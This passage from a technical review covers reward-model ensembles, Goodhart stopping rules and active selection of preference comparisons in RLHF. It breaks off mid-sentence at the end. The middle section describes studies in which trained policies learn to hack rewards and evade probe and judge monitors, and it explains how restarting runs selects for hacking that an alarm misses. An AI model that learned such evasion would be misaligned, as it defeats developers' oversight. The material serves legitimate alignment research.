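In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule for decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. The rule provably prevents overoptimization, given a limit on how wrong the proxy is. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function R is a list of the same length, and the policy's expected total reward is the dot product η · R.

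Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts of a reward that no policy can influence. Each reward function is then a direction in the space of policies, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions differ. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° an improvement in one does not indicate whether the other improves.

The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Training can at first move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, but when it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, at some angle φ to the proxy. φ grows as training continues, because training takes the steepest available direction first. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ, the angle between the direction of movement and the true reward is at most φ + θ. Once φ + θ exceeds 90°, the true reward may fall.

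The developer can detect this from the proxy alone. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is ‖R‖ cos φ, and φ + θ exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where J is the expected proxy reward. With θ = 10°, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below 17% of its largest possible value. With θ = 30° it stops at 50%, and with θ = 60° at 87%.

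Until the rule stops training, the true reward cannot fall if it is within θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of movement declines steadily, the rule also picks the policy on the training path with the highest worst-case true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, random decision problems and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising, and about four fifths of the experiments had no decline to prevent. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

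If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Setting θ too large only makes the run stop earlier than necessary.

### Whether disagreement can supply the angle

Ensemble members trained on the same task also differ by angles, which a developer can measure without knowing the true reward. The developer could use the largest of these angles as θ, though that may be a mistake.

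This works if the members' errors are independent. Suppose each member is the true reward plus its own error, and the errors are equally large and at right angles to each other and to the true reward. Then the cosine of the angle between two members is the square of the cosine of the angle between either member and the true reward. If two members are 41° apart, each is about 30° from the true reward, so the angle between members is a safe upper limit on each member's angle from the true reward.

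The guarantee fails when the ensemble members share an error, because their disagreement then underestimates their angle from the true reward. If the true reward has length 1, and each member has a shared error of length 1 and its own error of squared length 0.1, the members are about 18° apart, but each is 46° from the true reward. A developer who relied on the 18° figure would continue training until the proxy gain per unit of movement fell to about 30% of its maximum, but training should have stopped at 72%.

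Measuring the angle θ with outside labels avoids this problem. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments of the true reward, or from the learning method and the amount of data. Disagreement could then provide a lower limit on the larger of two members' angles from the true reward. If the members are 40° apart, at least one is 20° or more from the true reward.

The rule is also hard to apply to a language model. If a whole response counts as one action, the occupancy measure lists the probability of every possible response to every prompt, which is too long to compute. Developers could use the KL divergence as a rough measure of movement instead, but the proof does not cover that. They can still use the idea that a falling return on further movement calls for more caution, and that the amount depends on the error in the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues also propose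 using their results to detect when a learner needs more information about the true reward, which amounts to pausing the run to collect labels instead of ending it.

### Selection without a gradient

A common argument for stopping a run based on a separate signal is that training never optimizes that signal. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that stopping on a criterion that no gradient passes through is nothing like adding that criterion to the reward. Until the run stops, measuring the signal doesn't change the updates.

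Another commenter proposed an experiment in the style of Gao and colleagues. A developer would train two reward models on different samples of labels from a gold model, use one to train the policy and the other to decide when to stop, and then measure the resulting policy's gold score. This resembles the usual split between training and validation data. Variants could train the stopping model on deliberately difficult or altered examples. The experiment would also work well for testing stopping rules based on disagreement, because the gold score shows how far the checkpoint each rule selects falls short of the best one.

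Using disagreement to choose a checkpoint puts less optimization pressure on the signal than using it as a penalty. A developer who keeps one of 20 checkpoints makes a single choice among 20 options. A penalty affects the reward of every output, so 200 training steps with 256 outputs each use the signal 51,200 times. But keeping the signal out of training also requires a reward that is separate from it. If the policy trains on the mean of the same ensemble, the gradient passes through every member's score, even if it doesn't pass through the spread.

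Restarting training until a run finishes without an alarm selects for hacking that the alarm misses, even though no gradient is involved. Suppose a developer uses a new seed after each alarm and keeps the first run that finishes, and the alarm stops 80% of hacking runs and 10% of good ones. If half of all runs hack, 18% of those that finish are hacking runs, which is a large improvement. If 90% of runs hack, 67% of those that finish do, and getting one to finish takes almost four attempts on average. The developer may then be more confident in the final run because it passed a test that several others failed.

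Choosing the checkpoint with the least disagreement has a similar effect, because it favors policies that have barely changed but also policies whose hacks every ensemble member rewards. Adjusting the training settings after every alarm adds more selection, because the developer is then searching for settings that don't trigger the alarm.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide evidence on intermediate cases. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, medical chat and biography tasks with known loopholes. Their monitors were language-model judges or probes (small classifiers that read the policy's activations). In the coding task, they compared penalties of different strengths with screening, which drops flagged outputs from training without penalizing them.

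Interventions that gave the policy more information about the monitor suppressed more hacking, but the policy also learned to evade the monitor more often. Screening with a probe removed the penalty, which stopped the policy from changing its activations to evade the probe. Selection alone was still enough for some runs to learn to hack, using outputs that the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening with the judges brought no benefit. A stopping rule uses the signal far less often than screening does, so it should put less selection pressure on the policy, but Wong and colleagues did not report testing a stopping rule.

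They also found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. An ensemble's low false-alarm rate on the starting policy's outputs therefore does not show how well the alarm will work after several hundred training steps.

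One precaution against selection is to reserve an evaluator that plays no part in training, stopping, restarts or the choice of checkpoint, and to use it only on the final policy. Another reward model may not be independent enough. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell by 30% to 34% on the policies' outputs, compared with 43% for the training judge. Human labels on a random sample of the final policy's outputs are a better check, because they do not depend on the weaknesses the models share.

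## Choosing comparisons in simulated robotics and games

Human labels are expensive, so developers want the ones that will change the reward model most. Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, chooses them using several models that all fit the existing labels. The developer asks for a label on the example where they disagree most, because any answer will count against some of them. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel and colleagues used the uncertainty of a learned reward to decide what to ask a person, and Christiano and colleagues describe their own rule as similar.

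### How the 2017 rule works

Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, labeling and reward learning side by side. They chose each batch of queries in four steps:

1. They trained three reward predictors, each on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons collected so far. The comparisons held out of each predictor's training served as its validation set.
2. They cut the policy's trajectories into short clips and drew ten times as many random pairs as people would see.
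3. Each predictor forecast which clip in each pair a person would prefer.
4. People received the tenth of the pairs on which the forecasts varied most.

The forecasts in this description could be either probabilities or votes. Shin and colleagues interpret them as votes. If the predictors split on 30% of the candidate pairs, all of those pairs tie for the most disagreement, and people see a random third of them.

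### The test against random queries

To test the rule, Christiano and colleagues kept the three predictors but chose the queries at random. They also tried a single predictor with random queries, which tests the benefit of averaging predictors. A program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward supplied 700 labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each learning curve averages five runs for the robots and three for the games.

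The paper plots the results as curves without printing scores and doesn't name the tasks in which the rule made performance worse. Gleave and Irving later wrote that the rule had improved efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks, but they didn't list them either. Christiano and colleagues used eight robotics tasks and seven games, so three quarters would be about 11 of 15. With three runs per curve, one unlucky run can change which curve is higher, and where two curves cross, the winner depends on when training stops. The rule may well help more often than it hurts, but these results are too noisy to give a precise rate.

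Using fewer labels would also have saved little money at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computation for an Atari run cost about $25. Halving the labels would have saved $18 per run. The saving would be larger if experts did the labeling or each comparison took several minutes.

A year later, a team that included three of the same authors dropped the rule and chose clips at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each. They report that they chose clips at random because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates did not improve on random selection and slowed down the reward model's updates.

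The content of the clips made a much larger difference. Ibarz and colleagues started the policy from human demonstrations, so it already played sensibly when labeling began. In Q\*bert, a policy with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, preferences alone led to no progress. A selection rule can only rank existing clips, so if the policy never scores, no pair shows what scoring looks like. Robots that can plan a movement in advance are less limited, because new trajectories can be generated for comparison. Mehta and Losey do this for a robot arm, generating the trajectories whose ranking should reduce the uncertainty most.

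### Larger gains on harder robot tasks

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) improves the clips in another way. Before labeling starts, the policy explores with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first queries then show varied movements instead of random twitching, which is hard for people to compare.

The experiments compared three ways of choosing queries: at random, by disagreement among three reward models, and by entropy, which favors pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. A program again supplied perfect labels, and each result is an average of ten runs. With 1,400 labels, disagreement and entropy both beat random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged robot that learns to walk. Neither improved on random selection for the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots.

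Tasks for a robot arm followed the same pattern. The choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but disagreement and entropy generally did better on four harder tasks, such as opening a door. On easy tasks, labels for randomly chosen comparisons probably already determine the reward well enough, so choosing comparisons more carefully adds little.

The perfect labels in these tests also hid the entropy rule's main weakness, which is that it can keep selecting pairs with noisy labels.

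### Labelers who make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested these methods with imperfect simulated teachers. Their basic teacher prefers clip A to clip B with probability

σ(β · Σₜ γ^(H−t) · (r(A, t) − r(B, t))),

where H is the number of steps in a clip and r(A, t) is the true reward at step t of clip A. With β = 0 the teacher guesses, and as β grows it chooses the better clip more and more reliably. With γ below 1, early steps count less than late ones. Changing one setting at a time gives six teachers:

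| Teacher | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses with the probability above, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Discounts early steps, with γ = 0.9 |

The myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The "equal" teacher declares a tie when the two clips' rewards differ by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward for a clip of that length.

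In the main benchmark, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both often performed poorly with the "stochastic" and "mistake" teachers, which give wrong labels at random. Every method chose its queries by disagreement, with no random queries for comparison, so the results can't show whether selecting by disagreement made the wrong labels more harmful.

B-Pref separately compared six selection rules on Quadruped: random selection, disagreement, entropy, coverage, which picks pairs as different from each other as possible, and two hybrids, which apply coverage to the pairs with the most disagreement or entropy. It measured disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities, not of votes. Disagreement and entropy outperformed the other rules, while coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. This supports disagreement, but Quadruped is the robot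 on which PEBBLE had already found a benefit, and the ranking may not hold for robots on which disagreement had not helped.

Disagreement and entropy selected more tied pairs than the other rules did with the teacher who declares ties, but they still produced policies that earned more reward. Ties can be informative. If half of the ensemble members confidently predict that the first clip will win and half predict the second, a tie shows that they all overestimated the difference. A labeler forced to choose between two equally good clips would pick one at random, which would wrongly support half of the members.

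### Disagreement and information gain on recorded data

Shin and colleagues compared disagreement with information gain (also called mutual information). They used recorded movements for both the queries and the policy training, so the robots did not have to run again. Many standard datasets were poor tests of a reward model. On some, a policy trained with every reward set to zero or to a constant did about as well as one trained on the true reward. They therefore focused on five datasets where these uninformative rewards clearly hurt performance.

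The experiments started with labels for a few randomly chosen pairs, such as 5 for the mazes and 50 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each round, the selection rule then added one pair in the mazes and ten for HalfCheetah. The table's scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Task | Random queries | Disagreement | Information gain |
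|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah (random data) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging highway traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement did best on three tasks, and information gain and random selection each did best on one. According to the paper's discussion, disagreement beat random selection on all five tasks, but the traffic result contradicts this. Across all 16 datasets, including those that test the reward model poorly, disagreement beat random selection on 14, though by less than five points on six of those. Information gain beat random selection on 10 and lost to disagreement on 10.

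Three runs are too few to rank the query methods reliably. On the kitchen task, information gain beats disagreement in the table, but disagreement leads by 138.5 to 102.8 in the appendix, which uses an average that gives less weight to extreme runs. The results also depend on the policy-training algorithm. Dropout, which Shin and colleagues used as an alternative to an ensemble, often did worse than random queries in the main experiments but did better than the ensemble when they changed the algorithm.

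The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer information gain, even though information gain has the better theoretical justification. Part of the explanation may again be that the labels were perfect, so there were no noisy pairs for information gain to avoid.

The number of initial labels also affected how much selecting queries by disagreement helped. On HalfCheetah, it had a clear advantage when training started from 50 random labels and a smaller one with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few for the members' disagreement to be informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selection. A developer can't easily tell in advance how many labels would fall between those two points on a new task.

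In a small study, six people each labeled 100 random pairs, and the selection rules then chose among those pairs. Disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6 in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

### Why the most disputed pair can be a poor query

Three members give only a rough estimate of the variance, so pairs can rank highest partly by chance. If all candidate pairs were equally informative and the members' predictions followed a normal distribution, the highest-ranked tenth would still appear to have, on average, 3.3 times the true variance with three members and 2.2 times with seven. Some pairs are in fact more informative than others, but this estimation error hides part of the difference. Adding members reduces the error. On one dataset, Shin and colleagues raised the average score from 1,025 to 1,116 by increasing the ensemble from three members to seven, but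 14 members brought no further gain. Results with information gain depended less on the number of members, with scores of 1,089 for three and 1,092 for seven.

Some real disagreements concern behavior that no longer matters. For example, the ensemble members may disagree widely about an early clip of a robot thrashing on its back because few labels cover such movements, but resolving that disagreement won't help a policy that has already learned to walk. Choosing queries by information gain doesn't solve this problem, because information gain measures everything a label reveals about the reward, whether or not it affects the policy.

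Christiano and colleagues would ideally choose comparisons by the expected value of information, which is how much a label is expected to improve the policy, but they leave this to future work. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues call this measure intractable because it requires averaging over everything the retrained policy might do. Drawing candidates only from the policy's recent behavior takes less computation, but it can exclude unfamiliar behavior that the policy will reach later.

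People may also find a disputed pair hard to judge. With real human labels, the 2017 method never learned to beat the first level of Q\*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing. Confusion makes labels much less informative. Suppose half of the members give the first clip a 5% chance of winning and half give it 95%. A reliable label then provides about 0.49 nats of information. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, a label provides 0.29 nats, and at 40% it provides only 0.016, so it would take roughly 30 labels to learn as much as from one reliable answer. The variance among the members is the same in all three cases, so a variance rule would rank the pair equally high each time.

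Information gain helps with part of this problem. Because it favors pairs on which the members are confident but opposed, it avoids comparisons that they already recognize as close. But the members may be confident about a pair that a person can't judge. If the developer knows that people answer wrongly at a rate ε, each member's prediction p can be replaced by

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

before computing the information gain. Confusing pairs then lose most of their value, as in the example. This changes the ranking only if the developer can estimate ε separately for different kinds of clips, for instance from how often labelers contradict each other.

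A simpler remedy is to let people decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let labelers answer "tie" or "can't tell", and left out the pairs that people couldn't compare. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that on Quadruped, teachers who could skip a query or declare a tie were more useful than the oracle, which always had to pick a winner. Longer clips give people more context, but they take longer to watch.

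Finally, ranking pairs one at a time doesn't account for similar pairs in the same batch. In B-Pref, a session could contain 200 queries. If the robot stumbles in the same way in many clips, the ensemble members will disagree about all of them for the same reason, and people may have to answer nearly the same question dozens of times. The first few answers could settle it, but the whole batch is sent out before those answers come back.

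The hybrid rules in B-Pref are meant to prevent this. They keep the most uncertain pairs, describe each one by the states of both clips, and choose a subset so that no remaining pair is far from a chosen one. This didn't improve on plain disagreement or entropy in the Quadruped test. The reason may be that the rules measure distance by comparing states step by step, so two clips of the same stumble can look very different if one starts half a second later. The same two clips also count as a different pair if their order is reversed, although Lee and colleagues expect this to happen rarely.

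Smaller batches reduce duplication without requiring a measure of distance, because the ensemble members learn from each set of answers before the developer chooses the next queries. When Shin and colleagues raised the number of queries per round from 10 to 20 on HalfCheetah, the score from choosing queries by disagreement fell from 41.6 to 32.5 despite the additional labels. They attribute the drop to training settings tuned for ten queries per round, though duplicates could also explain it. Smaller batches require more frequent refitting, which takes more computation and can leave labelers waiting.

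## Choosing comparisons for language models

Comparing two language model outputs usually takes a person much longer than the few seconds needed to compare two robot clips, so choosing comparisons well could save more time. Gleave and Irving assume that comparing two article summaries takes five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work. But a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge than an untrained robot controller, so labels on randomly chosen pairs may teach it most of what it needs.

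### An early test on Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to choose which human labels to collect for a fine-tuned language model. They started from 92,858 existing human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, hid the labels, and used each selection rule to reveal 4,096 of them. To pick each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one the rule ranked highest. The reward models had 417 million parameters, and the ensemble members were fully fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

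They compared four rules:

- Random choice takes any of the 16.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.
- Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.
- The variance rule takes the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most.

Across five training seeds, none of the other three rules gave significantly better accuracy on held-out comparisons than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when Gleave and Irving tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

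People split almost evenly on some pairs of summaries and were nearly unanimous on others, so uncertainty sampling probably used many of its labels on noisy pairs. The variance rule should avoid such pairs, but it did no better.

The test also left little room for any selection rule to improve accuracy. A reward model of this size trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with the labelers on only 61.8% of test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a very good choice of 4,096 labels could probably have gained only a few percentage points.

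### Measuring disagreement against a known answer

Gleave and Irving considered three causes. The members' disagreement might be a poor measure of what the model doesn't know, the rule might choose comparisons poorly even with a good measure, or all the comparisons might be about equally informative.

To test the first, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated this oracle's predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. They could then compute the exact error on every comparison, as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and check whether that error was larger where the members disagreed more.

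The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Larger reward models raised it modestly. A similar variance rule had worked in robotics and games, so Gleave and Irving conclude that selection failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

Even with a correlation this low, disagreement can help find comparisons that the model predicts worse than usual. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution, the comparison with the most disagreement among 16 would have an error about 0.5 standard deviations above average with 3 ensemble members and 0.7 with 42. A perfect measure of error would find one about 1.8 standard deviations above average, so choosing by disagreement would miss most of the possible advantage.

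Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation is low because all members start from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, so members that start from the same state also stay close to each other. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. They also estimate from the trend that thousands of members might be enough, and suggest that a hypermodel, a network that turns random noise into the weights of a reward model, could replace that many separate models. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that separate pretraining runs make reward models disagree more, but they studied using the ensemble as a reward, not using it to choose which comparisons to label.

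The negative result has two main limits. It covers a single task, on which choosing at random may work unusually well. The rules also had only existing pairs to choose from, and Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs of summaries might be more informative.

### Letting the model write the candidates

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) generated new pairs and reported a large benefit. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two to compare. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro replaced the human rater. It scored both responses and drew the winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

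Dwaracherla and colleagues trained the reward model on 32 comparisons at a time and left the language model unchanged. To measure progress, they had the reward model pick the best of a set of Gemini Nano responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

To represent uncertainty, they used an epistemic neural network. It takes an extra input, an index, and each value of the index gives a different reward function, so drawing several values works like consulting several ensemble members. They compared two rules that use this uncertainty with two that don't:

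- Passive exploration takes two responses as the language model happens to write them.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favors responses with high predicted reward.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the predicted preference varies most, as Gleave and Irving's variance rule does.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward function and takes the response it scores highest, then draws others until one of them has a different favorite.

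Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than either passive exploration or Boltzmann exploration, the best rule tested that used a single reward model. The advantage over Boltzmann exploration matters more here, because both rules concentrate on good responses but only double Thompson sampling uses uncertainty.

Infomax did worse than double Thompson sampling, and an invented example shows why. Suppose two ensemble members score four responses as follows:

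| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −4 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −4 |

Member 1 gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and member 2 gives it 27%. They disagree more about C and D, with member 1 giving C a 5% chance of winning and member 2 giving it 95%. The variance is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, so infomax sends C and D to the rater. But a policy that follows either member will produce A or B, so learning which of C and D is worse would help the policy little, since both are bad answers. Double Thompson sampling picks A for member 1 and B for member 2, and the rater's label on that pair helps decide which answer the policy should give.

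Double Thompson sampling may also have an advantage when the members share an error. If every member gives its highest score to the same confident but wrong answer, each draw returns that answer. After a fixed number of tries, the rule pairs that answer with a response chosen at random, and the rater can mark the wrong answer as worse. Infomax may never show the wrong answer to a rater, because the members agree about it.

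### The selection rule in the 2026 experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* extended this work by training the policy as well, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater, again drawing each winner at random from a predicted probability. The algorithm handled 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
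2. An ensemble of 100 heads predicted, for every pair, the probability that the rater would prefer the first response.
3. The algorithm sent the rater the pair whose predictions had the largest variance across the heads.
4. It updated the reward model and then the policy before moving to the next 64 prompts.

In symbols, for each prompt x it chose

(y\*, y′\*) = argmax over y, y′ of Var[pᵢ(y preferred to y′ | x)],

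with the variance taken over the heads i = 1 to 100. This is infomax again, not double Thompson sampling.

To keep heads on one shared network from becoming nearly identical, the design builds each head's score from three parts:

scoreᵢ = main head + fixed random networkᵢ + trained correctionᵢ.

The random networks stay fixed during training. Each correction can learn to cancel its own random network where labels are plentiful, so the heads come to agree, but the random networks still make their scores differ where labels are scarce. The extra parts add well under 5% to the model's parameters. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also trains several heads on one frozen network, but keeps them diverse by holding each head near its own random starting weights. It then picks one head at random to guide exploration.

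In one example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the task is to decide whether a comment about water intake expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a reward model would learn almost nothing from a preference between them. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral." These pairs were chosen using the initial reward model, before it was trained on any labels. At that stage, the heads' disagreement can only reflect how differently the network represents the two responses, so part of the benefit may come from not asking people to compare two versions of the same answer.

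### How much of the tenfold gain comes from uncertainty

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. In offline training, the initial policy writes all the responses, and the developer collects every label before fitting the reward model and training the policy. The tenfold gain therefore combines the effects of updating the policy as labels arrive and choosing pairs by disagreement.

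The experiment separated the effect of online training from that of uncertainty-guided choice by including online training without uncertainty. This method used the same schedule and also drew 16 responses per prompt, but it sent the rater two of them at random. According to the paper, online training and uncertainty-guided choice each brought a large gain, so the full factor of ten can't be credited to disagreement. The paper shows the gap between the two methods only as curves, without a number.

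Even the gap between those two curves may come only partly from better labels. The online algorithm trains the policy partly on the two responses it sent to the rater, and the version with uncertainty trains in a similar way, so choosing pairs by disagreement also changes which responses the policy learns from. The version with uncertainty also had a larger main reward head, though a larger head didn't help the other methods.

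The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning to exploit the rater's errors. Because the rater is a large model, its choices are too complex for the policy's own reward model to capture easily. But it still applies one fixed scoring rule, whereas human labelers differ from each other and lose concentration.

The abstract also gives a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting the curve

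w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's win rate w after n choices, with a and b fitted separately. On this curve, the share of comparisons the policy loses shrinks by a constant factor each time n doubles. Extending both curves suggests that a million labels with the new algorithm would match a billion labels with offline training, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline runs used.

The projection is sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. Both projections assume that neither curve flattens.

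### Recent tests of other selection rules

Oh, Lee and colleagues reported a negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), also using fresh responses but no ensemble. They studied online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labeled pairs without fitting a separate reward model. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Several reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels.

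Their rule first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable. From those, it chose the pairs whose two responses differed most in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. This did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing and updating took about 20 times as long.

The result is only weak evidence about disagreement, because a large margin means the model is already confident about the pair. If every member of an ensemble shared that confidence, a disagreement rule would skip the pair. The selection rule did seem to help in one fragile setting. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with labels from a small DeBERTa reward model, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with selected ones. The drop with random pairs was so large because some seeds collapsed.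 The effect was much smaller with the two stronger models that Oh and colleagues trained on the same task.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to label, and it matched or beat static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data. Two of its methods also look for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, so these gains again do not isolate the effect of disagreement.

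*ActiveDPO* (2025) raises a different objection, that labels chosen with a separate reward model may improve that model without leading to a better policy after reinforcement learning. *ActiveDPO* therefore computes uncertainty from the language model it is training, and reports that different models benefit from different data.

### A pilot with three seeds

Afrin and Shihab tested disagreement among several reward models as a way to choose prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three rounds of DPO. In one version, the current policy wrote at least two responses to every prompt, and they kept the prompts whose responses had the highest average disagreement. The other version used the same number of random prompts. In both, the response with the higher mean ensemble score in each pair counted as better.

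A reward model outside the ensemble then scored the trained policies on 120 held-out prompts. Choosing comparisons by disagreement led to higher scores with all three training seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a gain three times the estimate.

With only three seeds, the exact test that Afrin and Shihab used could not have given a significant result. The test calculates how often differences of these sizes would be at least this one-sided if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. Two of the eight possible combinations of signs are as extreme as three positive differences, so the p-value is 0.25, the lowest that three seeds can produce. At least six seeds are needed for a p-value below 0.05.

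A more basic limitation is that the pilot's labels came from the ensemble itself, so they could not correct an error in its mean score. Disagreement could still have steered training toward useful prompts. But the main reason for sending disputed pairs to people is that their labels add information the ensemble lacks, and the pilot doesn't test this.

### Why the results conflict

The five studies that compared a selection rule with random or passive choice differ in almost every respect:

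| Study | Candidates | Ensemble | Labeler | Gain over random or passive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 comparisons from a fixed pool | Fine-tuned copies of one model | People | None significant |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 new responses to each prompt | Epistemic network on a frozen model | Simulated | Far fewer labels needed |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | 16 new responses to each prompt | 100 heads with fixed random networks | Simulated | Large, but no number given; over 10-fold against offline training |
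| Afrin and Shihab | Prompts, with new responses | Several reward models | The ensemble's mean | 0.023 (−0.023 to 0.069) |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs of new responses | None | Reward models and GPT-5 | None consistent |

The most obvious difference between the early failure and the later successes is that the successes used fresh responses. A pool of old comparisons contains responses from an earlier model, while 16 new responses give 120 possible pairs, all written by the policy that the labels are meant to improve. Fresh responses may be necessary for a large gain, but they don't guarantee one, since the last two studies in the table also used them and found no clear benefit.

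Human inconsistency may have weakened Gleave and Irving's selection results, but it can't be why disagreement tracked error so poorly in their oracle test. That test used simulated labels drawn from known probabilities, and the correlation between disagreement and error still reached only 0.36. Their selection experiments used real people, whose disagreements are hard to predict, while both successful studies used simulated raters. Those simulators were noisy too, because they drew each winner at random.

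The results fit only part of the explanation based on shared pretraining. The 100 heads in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* share even more than Gleave and Irving's members did, since each of those members could adjust its whole network, so useful selection doesn't require separate pretraining. The fixed random networks may have supplied the missing diversity. The larger number of heads may also have helped, although going from 3 to 42 members had raised the correlation only modestly. The 2026 experiment reports win rates but not the correlation between the heads' disagreement and their errors. Running the oracle test on this kind of ensemble would show whether its uncertainty estimates are better or whether fresh responses made the difference.

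Whether a rule selects prompts or only responses may also matter. In both successful studies, prompts arrived at random and the rule chose only between responses to the same prompt. In the three studies without a clear gain, the rule also influenced which prompts received labels. Selecting prompts can fill the training data with unusual or ambiguous requests, while the evaluation uses ordinary ones. Selecting only responses leaves the mix of prompts unchanged and prevents a batch from filling up with near-copies of one disputed question, which was a problem in the robotics experiments. With only five studies, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it is easy to test by running both kinds of selection with the same ensemble.

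The studies also measured different outcomes. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on a random sample of comparisons, which favors choosing queries at random because the reward model is then trained on the same kind of data it is tested on. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how well the reward model found the best responses. Labels that show which of two excellent answers is better help a great deal with that task but may hardly change average accuracy.

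### Controls for a conclusive test

Disputed prompts can differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with what the reward models have yet to learn. They may be longer or harder, or they may produce larger changes to the policy. Afrin and Shihab therefore list four comparison groups, of which their pilot included only the first:

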